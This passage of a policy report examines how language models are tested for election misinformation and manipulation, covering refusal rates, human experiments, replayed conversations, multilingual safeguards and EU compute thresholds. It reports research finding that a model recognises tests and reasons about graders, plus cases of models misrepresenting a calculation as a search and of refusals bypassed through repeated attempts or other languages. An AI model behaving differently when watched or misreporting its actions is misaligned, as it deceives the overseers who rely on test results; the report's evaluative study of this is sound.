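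The researchers then tested whether the text would pass as human, which refusals cannot show. They asked 2,340 people in Britain to sort items into human-written and AI-written. For nine of the 13 models, people took the AI text for human more than half the time. The figure for Llama 3 was 62%, and text from two models passed as human more often than text written by people. The average across models was lower, at 44%, for a false date change in London's local elections. Most models did best on social media posts and replies, the kind of text the operator needs. Participants saw 15 items from the same model at each stage, which gave them a better chance to notice repeated phrases than a voter who sees one comment under a news story.

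#### Repeated attempts

A refusal rate also needs some arithmetic before it means much, because people can ask again. Suppose a model refuses a certain request 98% of the time, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that all of 50 attempts fail is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 36%. Someone who tries 50 times therefore succeeds at least once about 64% of the time. After 200 attempts the figure is about 98%. (The 2% success rate is invented.)

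Real attempts are not independent. A model may refuse one wording every time, but if another wording works, the operator can reuse it and succeed much more often. A test that reports only the average over many wordings is therefore a poor measure of how often a determined person would succeed with the best wording they could find.

How much a 2% success rate matters also depends on how much text someone needs. To get 10,000 comments at one comment per successful reply, the operator would have to send about 500,000 requests, which a provider that monitors its service could hardly overlook. At 20 comments per successful reply, he would need about 25,000 requests. The same refusal rate could be a useful obstacle on a monitored service but only a minor nuisance if he ran the model on his own computer.

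#### Who counts, and which version

Tests of misuse need a judge to decide whether each reply is a refusal. The Turing Institute team used a language model as the judge and checked it against 100 replies that they had labelled by hand. It was 96% accurate for refusals and 86% accurate for the other categories. The choice of judge can change the result of a whole study. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran 60,112 scored tests on six models, covering bias, flattery, truthfulness and unnecessary refusals. Using software that looks for typical refusal phrases as the judge would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. Switching from multiple-choice to open questions moved measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points on the items where format mattered. None of these tests concerned disinformation, but a provider that designs its own test of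 fake comments must also choose a judge and a question format.

Testers must also choose which version of the model to test. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, point out that testing the finished model gives only a lower bound on the harm it could do, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. Testing a version that does not refuse estimates what someone could do if the safeguards failed. They want companies to report both results. A model with dangerous abilities and reliable refusals may be acceptable as an online service but not as a download. They reviewed published reports and found that few companies had tested both versions. The Code of Practice now calls for something similar where appropriate.

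The second test can be very informative for weapons, since the model may lack the knowledge. For short comments, the outcome is predictable because even older models write them well. Testers would need to know whether a new model's text affects people more than text the operator can already get.

### Experiments on people

Google DeepMind measured effects on people directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine experiments on public policy, personal finance and health, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. DeepMind had already used the method for the published safety results of the model tested, Gemini 3 Pro, so a large provider can run this test for an actual release.

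In the policy experiments, each participant rated a proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. One group then read cards that argued mostly for one side. The other two groups discussed the proposal with the model for at least five exchanges, while it argued for one side without disclosing this goal. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics with one of these groups. With the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. Afterwards, participants rated the proposal again and could sign a petition and donate part of a small bonus to a campaign group the researchers had made up.

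A second language model checked the replies for eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency and attacks on an outside group. It found at least one of them in 30.3% of replies when the first model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the goal. Both versions changed more beliefs than the cards did and persuaded more people to sign the petition. But the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two versions in any policy outcome.

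Some tactics may have made the model less persuasive. Participants whose conversations included appeals to guilt or fear were less likely to move towards the model's position, while those whose conversations included attacks on an outside group were more likely to. These results are only suggestive, because they are correlations and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made.

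Counting manipulative tactics is much cheaper than recruiting 10,000 people, but judging by the policy results, it is a poor substitute. The earlier British experiment on political persuasion is consistent with those results, since facts and evidence worked better than moral appeals tailored to the listener. A provider could train its model to sound less manipulative without changing its influence on voters. The count still has some value, because many people object to a chatbot that plays on their fears whether or not it succeeds.

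Results differed for the other topics. In finance, the version with instructions to manipulate strengthened more people's existing beliefs than the version with only a goal. In health, the version with only a goal was less effective than the cards at strengthening existing beliefs. Participants in India also responded differently from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. An experiment in London would therefore be weak evidence about Slovak voters, and a provider that wanted to know how they respond would have to recruit Slovak voters.

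Simulated participants cannot easily replace real people in these tests. When the researchers had simulated participants talk to the model, manipulative tactics appeared more often than in conversations with real people, so testers who relied on simulations would have overestimated how often people encounter these tactics.

Akbulut and colleagues tested the model as the manipulator and acknowledge that they left out its use as a tool for writing deceptive material for other campaigns. This is the most serious gap for the operator's comments, because the people who read them never talk to the model.

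Testers could adapt the design by showing participants an invented town's news page, with comments underneath about a local vote, and asking them afterwards when the vote takes place. One group would see comments written by the new model, another by an older model and a third by people. If the new model's comments misled 12% of readers and the older model's misled 11% (invented figures), the new model would add very little risk. The comparison of Russian propaganda articles before and after DC Weekly adopted AI worked in much the same way.

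Even this would measure only what people believe, not how they act, because nobody can ethically give real voters a false polling date to see how many stay at home. The page would also leave out the platform's ranking and checks on new accounts, which affect whether a comment reaches anyone, and replies from neighbours who point out that the date is wrong.

### Replaying real conversations

Refusal tests and experiments both depend on situations that testers invent. OpenAI has tried replaying real conversations instead. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after identifying details were automatically removed. Their method has four steps.

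1. Take a random conversation with the current model and cut it off after one of the user's messages.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Use another model to check the reply for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, and work out how common each kind is.
4. After release, make the same count in real conversations and compare the two.

The fourth step is the method's main attraction because it makes a safety test a prediction that can be proved wrong. The researchers looked first at behaviours that became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases (92%), while an older OpenAI test, made up of prompts that had caused problems before, did so in 7 (54%). Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the gap narrows when smaller changes are included, with the simulation correct in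 20 of 27 cases and the older test in 16.

Predicting the actual rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the researchers settled their forecasts after the model's release but before they saw the results. Overall, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that each behaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The largest error was for the behaviour of using the web browser as a calculator and presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the live service, which engineers may be able to reduce.

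None of the 20 categories covers deceiving the public. The nearest are propaganda for extremist causes and help with non-violent illegal acts. A request to mislead German voters about polling day might fall under the second, but only if the grading model identified such deception as a crime. Several categories cover deceiving the user, for instance about whether the model has finished a task, but they would usually miss an error like the wrong date given to the Leipzig voter. OpenAI counts a "fabricated fact" when the model's reasoning indicates that the information is untrue, and the reasoning behind a wrong date usually contains no such indication.

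Even if OpenAI added a category for fake political comments, the sample would be a bad place to look for them, because it leaves out the developer interface that a script would use to send its requests. It also leaves out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who have not allowed OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models. A person planning a covert campaign has good reason to be in one of these excluded groups.

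The rarity of misuse is a separate problem. Suppose, to use invented figures, that operators account for 1,000 of every 100 million conversations. A random sample of 200,000 would contain about two of their conversations, too few to show whether a new model helps them more than the old one. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could oversample risky conversations and then correct for the oversampling.

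They also recognise that old conversations may not reveal the risks of new abilities. If no current model can manage thousands of separate conversations with voters, few users will have asked for that, so replaying their messages will not show that the next model can.

The method looks much more promising for model errors, because ordinary users often ask about elections and a tester can check the replies against official answers. Outsiders could run a rough version of the test. Williams and colleagues repeated theirs with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024, and the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. A university could use such a collection to compare several companies' models, although few of its questions would concern next spring's elections.

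### Manual review of an open-weight model

The last method relies on people who try to get harmful text out of a model and judge the results themselves. The Swiss AI Initiative did this before it released Apertus 1.5, a family of open-weight models, in October 2026. The reviewers worked in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. They included Serbian because many people in Switzerland speak it, but models have much less Serbian text to learn from. For disinformation and other kinds of misuse, they tested the models as planned for release and with their refusals removed, which is a sensible precaution with open-weight models.

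One test imitated an influence operation. The reviewers gave the model detailed personas and real examples of the writing they wanted, and asked for account profiles, posts and short articles. In several languages with little training text, free online detectors flagged everything the model produced as machine-written.

Passing a detector test gives little reassurance about misuse by an operator, because hardly anyone who reads a comment checks it with a detector. Such detectors are also unreliable, especially for short comments. Participants in the Turing Institute's study often could not recognise text from much older models. A better pass condition would have been whether native speakers believed that a neighbour had written the comment.

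Some propagandists publish false stories in the hope that chatbots will absorb and repeat them. In a second test, the reviewers asked the models about known examples of these stories and about territories that several countries claim. The models repeated few falsehoods and showed little partiality. These results are some evidence of their reliability for honest users, but they do not measure whether an operator could misuse the models.

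The review did not specifically cover electoral advice, so it would not have caught a wrong polling date. It found that the models consistently warned users about harmful health claims in the other languages but not in Serbian, where they were also more likely to accept a false premise about a lawsuit. The reviewers let the release go ahead because the models still did better than other widely used open-weight models. The Code's exception for models that are "similarly safe or safer" also relies on comparison with other models.

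Manual review can find faults that no test item covers, and a skilled reviewer will notice when a Slovak comment sounds like a translation. But the published account of the influence-operation test omits the number of attempts and the success rate, so another team cannot tell whether the next version is better or worse.

Reviewers also need to check whether models refuse harmless requests. In the smaller Apertus model, the final stages of training raised the refusal rate on a set of difficult borderline requests from about 8% to more than 80%. Some of those requests deserved a refusal, but an increase this large suggests that ordinary users will notice more refusals too.

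### China's pass marks

China has gone further than Europe in attaching scores to such tests. According to Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the binding rules are the Interim Measures of 2023, and an early draft of the test requirements was a supporting document. The final version, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), is a national standard that has been in force since 1 November 2025. It is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion, and supports the process companies use to file those services with the authorities.

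| What testers check | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of replies | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% free of every listed risk |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The 90% mark is in the standard's main requirements. The two marks for refusals come from an appendix of recommended methods.

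A reply fails the content test if it contains any of 31 listed risks. These include discrimination, breaches of copyright, defamation and "false and harmful information", as well as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, undermining national unity and harming the national image. Both a false polling date and an accurate article about a famine or a massacre could therefore fail. The standard sets a numerical pass mark, but deciding what counts as a failure is harder, and the state has made that decision partly to protect itself. Chinese models' refusals to discuss Taiwan or the Tiananmen massacre are consistent with such a list.

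Truth has proved harder to score. The 2023 draft of the Interim Measures required generated content to be "true, accurate". In *Dual Governance*, Ghosh and Lakshmi (2023) objected that regulators would have to define "true" and ways to test for it. The 2025 standard calls on providers to use technical measures to make replies more accurate, in line with common scientific knowledge and "mainstream perception", but sets no minimum accuracy score.

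A model could also pass both tests while failing every question about false and harmful information. The bank of 2,000 questions need only include 50 on this subject, or 2.5% of the total, so a model could fail all 50 and still score above 90% by doing well on the rest. The refusal test need only include 20 such questions among 500, so a model that complied with all 20 and refused all the others would score 96% and pass. A European version would need a separate pass mark for each risk.

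Some of the standard's design would be worth copying. It covers every language that a service supports, so a test of a service offered in Slovakia would include Slovak. It has providers update their test questions every month. It tests for unnecessary refusals as well as missing ones, which makes it harder for a model to pass by refusing everything. Besides testing, providers must monitor what users enter and set rules for suspending service to those who repeatedly enter forbidden material.

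It is uncertain how strictly companies follow these requirements. The standard's American translators doubt that the authorities can enforce its more demanding parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

### Models that recognise tests

Passing a test is useful evidence only if a model behaves in tests as it does with the public. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It classified between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, depending on the type, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. It seems to have relied largely on format, such as exam-like phrasing.

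A model that can recognize a test when someone asks about it may not be thinking about it otherwise, so the researchers also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 writes before it replies. In two groups of tests meant to catch scheming or cheating, this reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Reasoning about how someone might be checking or grading the reply was much more common, appearing in 62% to 76% of cases in these tests and 0.12% of real conversations. Such reasoning was also more likely to affect what the model did in these tests than in the replayed conversations.

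None of the tests involved fake comments, so these figures don't show how much suspecting a test would change a model's refusals to write them. But a model would probably refuse more readily if it suspected a test, which would make misuse look harder than it is. Tests written from a template may be especially easy to recognise. For example, a request for a tweet by a right-wing resident complaining about a change in the voting date does not sound much like one from a real customer.

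Replayed conversations largely avoid this problem. In the simulations, all three measures of awareness stayed within 2.6 times their level in real use. A provider could test for misuse in the same way by replaying requests from accounts it has closed for running influence operations. Those requests would contain the disguises and languages that real operators use, and the provider would already know what the operators did with the text. However, only the provider has these requests, so outside evaluators would depend on its cooperation. The collection would also leave out operators who were not caught.

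### No agreed pass mark for manipulation

Suppose a provider runs DeepMind's experiment on a new model and finds that conversations with it change the minds of 30% of participants, compared with 25% for its predecessor (invented figures). Someone then has to decide whether 30% is too high. Akbulut and colleagues offer a way to measure manipulation but no threshold for stopping a release, and under the Code each provider defines its own tiers of risk.

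To set a common threshold, a regulator would first have to choose what to count. A limit on persuasion would penalise a model that changes people's minds with accurate facts and good arguments, which most people would consider a benefit. Counting manipulative tactics avoids that problem, but there was no sign in the policy experiments that more tactics meant more influence. The remaining option is to count false beliefs, such as the share of participants who leave with the wrong polling date. This measure is the easiest to defend because answers can be checked against an official one, but it covers only a small part of manipulation and misses campaigns built on true but misleading stories.

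Combining test results into one safety score would not solve the problem. Gringras estimated the reliability of such a score across four kinds of safety test at 0.25, where 1 is perfect, but the data were compatible with anything from 0 to 0.88. Gringras concludes that a single score is not a sound basis for deciding whether to release a model.

Comparing a new model with older ones is more practical. Testers can use the same participants, languages and questions for both, so many of the arguments about scale no longer apply. OpenAI's results also suggest that tests predict the direction of large changes better than exact rates. Such comparisons could warn of a sharp increase in a model's ability to mislead people in long conversations, but they would probably show little change between models for two-sentence comments.

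A comparison also needs a limit for deciding whether to release a model, and neither the science nor the Code provides one. Two providers could both follow the Code's procedure and get identical results from the same experiment, yet one could release its model while the other held it back.

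## Whether fairness tests bear on misinformation

Testers who compare a new model with an old one usually look at average results, which can hide misinformation that affects only some languages, groups or political views.

### Errors that disappear in an average

Suppose a regulator lets chatbots get at most 5% of election questions wrong. One model gets 4% wrong in English, which makes up 95% of its traffic, and 12% wrong in a smaller language, which makes up the other 5% (invented figures). Its average error rate is

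0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 12% = 4.4%

The model passes, although speakers of the smaller language get wrong answers three times as often.

If testers chose 1,000 questions in proportion to traffic, only 50 would be in the smaller language. The model would get about six of those wrong, or 12%, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the testers could not be sure that the model did worse than in English. With 500 questions in each language, they would find a gap of about eight points, with a margin of error of about three.

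A safety test would also catch the problem if the 5% limit applied to each language separately. That would be a better rule than a limit on the gap alone, because a provider could close the gap by making the English answers worse.

Gaps in accuracy between languages depend heavily on the model. In *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for Baltic and Nordic languages* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o answered history questions well in every language tested. Smaller models answered questions about Lithuanian history less accurately in Baltic languages, including Lithuanian, than in Nordic ones.

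*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) covers Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a minority language spoken in Saxony, Germany. In a task that tested knowledge of local facts, with three possible answers, small models did barely better than guessing. But when the prompt supplied the facts, large models kept to them almost as well in Upper Sorbian as in English. Another model, acting as judge, gave them average faithfulness scores of 4.85 in Upper Sorbian and 4.97 in English. Fluency fell more, from about 4.4 in English to 3.5 in Upper Sorbian.

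This is encouraging for polling dates. A town hall could probably remove much of the gap in accuracy by connecting its chatbot to the official election calendar, and awkward wording does voters little harm if the date is right.

### Weaker safeguards in smaller languages

A model may also refuse harmful requests less reliably in some languages. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 1,400 harmful requests in each of 12 European languages. The table gives the share of requests that produced a harmful reply for seven of the languages.

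| Language | Smaller model (8 billion parameters) | Larger model (70 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| German | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Polish | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Slovak | 12.2% | 2.4% |
| Lithuanian | 15.4% | 4.9% |
| Slovenian | 33.7% | 7.4% |
| Latvian | 34.6% | 5.6% |

Someone testing the smaller model only in English and German would have thought its safeguards excellent. The larger model had much smaller gaps between languages, and it complied slightly more often in English than in Slovak.

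Some of the differences may come from the test itself. The researchers had models write the requests separately in each language, so the Latvian requests were not translations of the English ones. Other models judged the replies, and may judge them better in some languages than in others. The rates also average 14 kinds of harm, so they do not show how often either model would write false election comments in Slovak.

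Providers can reduce such gaps. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that refusal training in English alone was not enough to make a model safe in other languages, but training in several languages improved safety without reducing the model's general knowledge.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found a smaller difference overall, with safeguards in other languages only slightly weaker than those in English. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's refusals. The exercise also showed that human graders are still necessary, especially for subtle harms, so a provider that wants to test Slovak properly needs Slovak speakers.

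Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, tested how Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini blocked prompts about elections in ten languages in 2024, and found major inconsistencies between the languages. A chatbot that blocks fewer prompts in a language is easier for propagandists to use, but one that blocks more is more likely to leave voters' honest questions unanswered. A fairness test that counts only refusals can't distinguish these two problems, so it needs separate sets of harmful and harmless requests.

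Speakers of some languages may also be less protected from misinformation after it is published. Platforms can use language models to check whether fact-checkers have already dealt with a claim in a new post. *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) found that models were worse at this in several languages, including Czech, Hungarian, Polish and Slovak.

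### Voting advice in the Netherlands

The Dutch data protection authority tested chatbots as voting advisers before the October 2025 parliamentary election. It built voter profiles from the statements in Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established online tools that compare people's views with the parties' positions. According to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Fact check*, the authority created 200 profiles for each party in parliament and tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat. It asked the chatbots which three parties best fitted each profile and compared the answers with the party it had based the profile on.

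Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that chatbots' voting advice put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts the split at about 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA. Four parties, including the Christian Democrats (CDA), almost never came first, even when a profile exactly matched their views.

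Since every party had the same number of profiles, a reliable adviser would have put each party first about equally often. With 15 parties, for example, the first places of any two would have added up to about 13% of cases.

In its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes a "vacuum cleaner effect", in which the chatbots sent most progressive profiles to one party and most conservative profiles to another. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a model may pick the party that looks like a safe choice for one end of the spectrum and fail to distinguish between parties with similar views. But the young right-wing party JA21 came up surprisingly often despite getting less media coverage, so coverage alone does not explain the results.

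International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, calls the skewed advice a form of misinformation. The label is reasonable when a voter asks which party fits her views and is given the wrong one. An ordinary accuracy test could have found those errors, but it would not have shown which parties gained from them. If 10,000 voters followed bad advice scattered evenly across the parties, many of the errors would cancel out, but if the advice sent them all to the same two parties, it could change the distribution of seats. The Dutch test measured only the advice, not how many people followed it.

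Chatbot companies had said they were taking steps to prevent voting advice, but the authority found that these often failed. The problem returned before the municipal elections of March 2026, when voting aids built on language models gave wrong information and even recommended parties that were not standing. *Vragen van het lid Bikker* (Bikker and Heerma, 2026) records a member of parliament's questions and the interior minister's replies. The minister said that such tools remained unreliable even under very strict instructions, and that no Dutch body had the power to act against unreliable AI voting aids. He also said that model providers had a responsibility to prevent bias, under the supervision of the AI Office.

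### A slant too small to notice

Slant is harder to see when people ask a model to improve their own posts than when they ask for voting advice, which names a party that someone can check. To study this, Tsirtsis and colleagues had nine models draft or edit social media posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. Software then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the researchers compared the scores before and after editing.

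The main editing experiment included only posts that stayed on the same side of the issue after editing, since a user would probably reject an edit that reversed their opinion. The edits still moved opinions in consistent directions. Google's Gemma 3 12B, for example, made posts more favourable on every topic in that experiment except atheism. Models from other companies showed largely similar patterns.

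A safety test would probably miss this, because an edited post can be lawful, contain no false statement and take the side its writer intended. Asking the model for its own opinion would not reliably reveal the slant either. On atheism, the models expressed favourable views but tended to edit posts in the opposite direction. To detect the slant, testers would have to compare many original posts with their edited versions.

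The researchers used a mathematical model to estimate what such edits could do across a social network. Each person starts with an opinion between 0 and 1, then repeatedly updates it after reading other people's posts:

new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in the posts they read

The number λ measures how stubborn a person is. A person with λ = 1 never changes their mind. AI edits affect the second part of the equation, because readers see the edited opinion instead of the one the writer held. Readers' opinions shift slightly, they write posts that reflect the shift, and the AI edits those posts too.

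In a simple version, everyone is equally stubborn, influence is balanced across the network, and AI edits every post. Suppose the average starting opinion is 0.5, the AI moves each opinion a tenth of the way towards 0.7, and λ is 0.3. One round of editing adds 0.02 to the average opinion. The formula for the long-run change is

0.02 × 0.7 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.038

The final shift is therefore almost twice the size of the original nudge. In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with 60% using AI to edit their posts, the shift was up to 8.9 times as large as the one-off nudge.

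These are simulations, and nobody has measured such an effect on a live platform. The 8.9 figure is the highest across different assumptions about users. LinkedIn has dropped its AI post-improvement feature, which was one of the most prominent real examples. The editing experiments are good evidence that the slant exists, but its effect on public opinion is uncertain.

Tsirtsis and colleagues see a "severe accountability gap" in EU law. They think it is unclear whether the AI Act requires providers to test for these nudges or disclose them. They doubt that a slanted edit would count as a systemic risk under the Act, since it need not be false, illegal or discriminatory. They are also unsure whether a court would treat it as a systemic risk under the Digital Services Act. That law does cover harm to civic discourse, which a collection of true statements could cause, so a measured effect on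 a real platform would greatly strengthen the case for action.

### Falsehoods about minorities

Misinformation and discrimination overlap when a false claim targets a protected group, such as an ethnic or religious minority. Around the 2025 Dutch election, people posted AI-generated images and songs about politicians and new centres for asylum seekers, often without disclosing that they had used AI. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens discusses these posts alongside other AI content that can contribute to discrimination.

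A text version might be a comment falsely claiming that asylum seekers attacked three women in a Leipzig park. A safety test can check whether a model will write the comment, and a fairness test can change only the group named and compare the refusal rates. If a model refuses 95% of such requests about one minority and 70% about another (invented figures), the average of 82.5% does not show that the second group is less protected.

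The group may also be the intended audience of the misinformation. Someone could ask a model to write a message in Hungarian falsely telling Slovakia's Hungarian-speaking minority that they need an extra document to vote. Testing the model only in Slovak would not show whether it refuses to write that message.

Fairness tests that swap one group for another do not catch selective use of the truth. A model that accurately summarised crimes by people of any nationality would pass such a test, even if a propagandist published only the summaries about one nationality.

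### Why political fairness has no agreed measure

When a model gives a polling date, fairness can mean being equally accurate in every language. Fairness is harder to define for answers about politics because three reasonable measures can conflict: equal treatment of parties, attention in proportion to their votes, and fidelity to evidence.

Suppose a party with 30% of the vote says crime in Leipzig has doubled, a party with 3% says it has fallen, and official figures show a fall. Equal treatment would give both claims the same space and tone, while proportional treatment would give the larger party ten times as much space. A chatbot that follows the evidence has to say that the larger party is wrong, and a test that counts critical sentences about each party might record this as bias.

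*Polistemics* (2026) tests models as sources of political information in Germany and the Netherlands. It measures equal treatment by comparing how often answers about each party meet the study's criteria, then repeats the test with the party names hidden. A large change in the results suggests that the names affected the answers. The audit of Grok's explanations of abortion posts also measured equal treatment, and found that Grok echoed pro-life posts about 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice ones.

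The choice of measure also affects how bad the Dutch results look. The two parties the chatbots favoured were forecast to win the most seats, so the preference would look less strange compared with the polls than with the voter profiles. But a chatbot could match every party's share of the vote and still give most individual voters the wrong advice. Voting advice is better judged by how well it fits the voter's stated views, because the voter asked for advice based on those views.

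Van der Burgt wants chatbots to refuse to give any voting advice. That would treat all parties equally, but voters would still want help comparing them. A useful alternative is Wahl.Chat, built for the 2025 German election, which answers questions about parties from their manifestos and indicates when a party has not addressed the subject. Testers can check those answers against the manifestos without deciding which party is right.

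Even an agreed measure would need testing in each language. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) cites research in 14 languages, including Czech, which found that a model's political orientation varied significantly with the language. DeepMind's manipulation results from Britain and the United States likewise did not carry over to India.

### When the user supplies the slant

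Fairness tests are most useful for people who want honest help, such as a Slovak voter asking for a polling date or a resident asking for clearer wording. The operator of a fake-comment scheme chooses the comments' slant himself, so a politically balanced model would write for him as readily as for his opponents.

Equally strong safeguards in every language would somewhat hinder a person using a model to write fake comments, since he could no longer get around its refusals in English by switching to Slovak. But a fairness test that compares languages would miss a model that writes fake comments equally readily in all of them.

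## Whether the duties reach the people who misuse models

Better safeguards hinder the operator only if he uses a model that has them. The AI Act requires a provider to test for harmful manipulation only if its model has systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The operator can choose a smaller model, or a service that European authorities cannot easily reach.

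### How to estimate a model's training total

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an approximation that works for many large language models:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

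6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

That is 63% of the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates that are off by up to 30%, and this model would stay below the threshold even if its true total were 30% higher. A model of the same size would cross the threshold after training on about 24 trillion tokens.

The Commission also uses a lower threshold of 10^23 operations, above which it normally treats a model that generates language as a general-purpose model. The first row below is one of the Commission's examples. The second uses approximate figures for the larger version of Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, and the third is invented.

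| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Provider's normal duties for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | None of those for general-purpose models |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Technical documents, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| 200 billion | 15 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 | The same, plus testing for systemic risks and reducing them |

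*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, explains why regulators count training operations. A provider can estimate the total before training starts, outsiders can potentially check it, and it roughly tracks how much money the provider has. With the chip speed and utilisation that the Commission assumes in one example, a company would need 5,000 advanced chips for about 47 days to reach 10^25 operations. These advantages have little to do with how well a model deceives people.

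### Too many models above the line

The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code had written it for 5 to 15 providers and feared that hundreds of models would soon cross the threshold. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they suggested that the Commission could update the threshold, give providers a quick and reliable way to contest it, explore measures of what models can do, or announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. Erben and colleagues likewise think the threshold works best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

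The Commission can change the figure without reopening the whole EU AI Act, and *Article 51* requires it to amend the thresholds when they no longer reflect the state of the art. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, the Commission planned to brief governments on an update that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

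In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that in April the Commission still had not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to exceed the threshold in the coming months.

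In the meantime, a provider above the threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe, because it considers safeguards part of the provider's duties.

### Short comments do not need a frontier model

For short deceptive text, the more serious worry is that the threshold of 10^25 training operations is too high. In the Alan Turing Institute's study, people usually mistook Llama 3's text for human writing. Both versions of Llama 3 available at the time, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, took fewer than 10^25 operations to train. People judged text from two models in the study to be human more often than text by human writers, so a larger model has little room to do better on that measure. The study included none of today's leading models, so it does not show exactly how they compare.

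The gap between large and small models is larger in conversation. In the British persuasion experiment, the best standard version of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's most advanced models, moved opinion about twice as far as the small Llama 3.1 8B did without help. A duty limited to the largest models therefore makes more sense for chatbots that argue with voters than for two-sentence comments.

A model's training total also leaves out some of the ways small models improve. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. The Commission counts the operations used to write those answers, unless the answers are publicly available, but not the operations that trained the larger model. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that companies were also making models more capable by letting them reason longer before answering, which a threshold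 based on training may miss. Erben and colleagues agree that the link between training and ability has weakened. This matters a good deal for cyberattacks but much less for the operator, who could already get what he needs from an older model.

Lowering the threshold would not solve his case either. By 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that reached 10^23 operations, and another 126 that might have, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. A threshold low enough to cover models that run on home computers could require many developers to test for manipulation, and the AI Office's small evaluation unit would have to check their reports. Copies that people had already downloaded would still work.

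Over time, the duties may miss more of the models that can do harm. The Commission does not treat "high-impact capabilities" as a fixed level, because the term refers to whatever the most advanced models can do. In a few years, a provider could therefore argue that a model covered today no longer qualifies, even though its comments would deceive voters just as well as before.

### The operator's own duties

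Suppose an operator uses a model to write 10,000 comments in German and Slovak that give a false polling date. The AI Act may apply to him as well as to the model's provider. Article 2, as printed in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), covers deployers located in the EU. The Act also covers deployers elsewhere if their system's output is used in the EU. If a client pays him for the campaign, he is probably a deployer and has to disclose that a machine wrote the comments.

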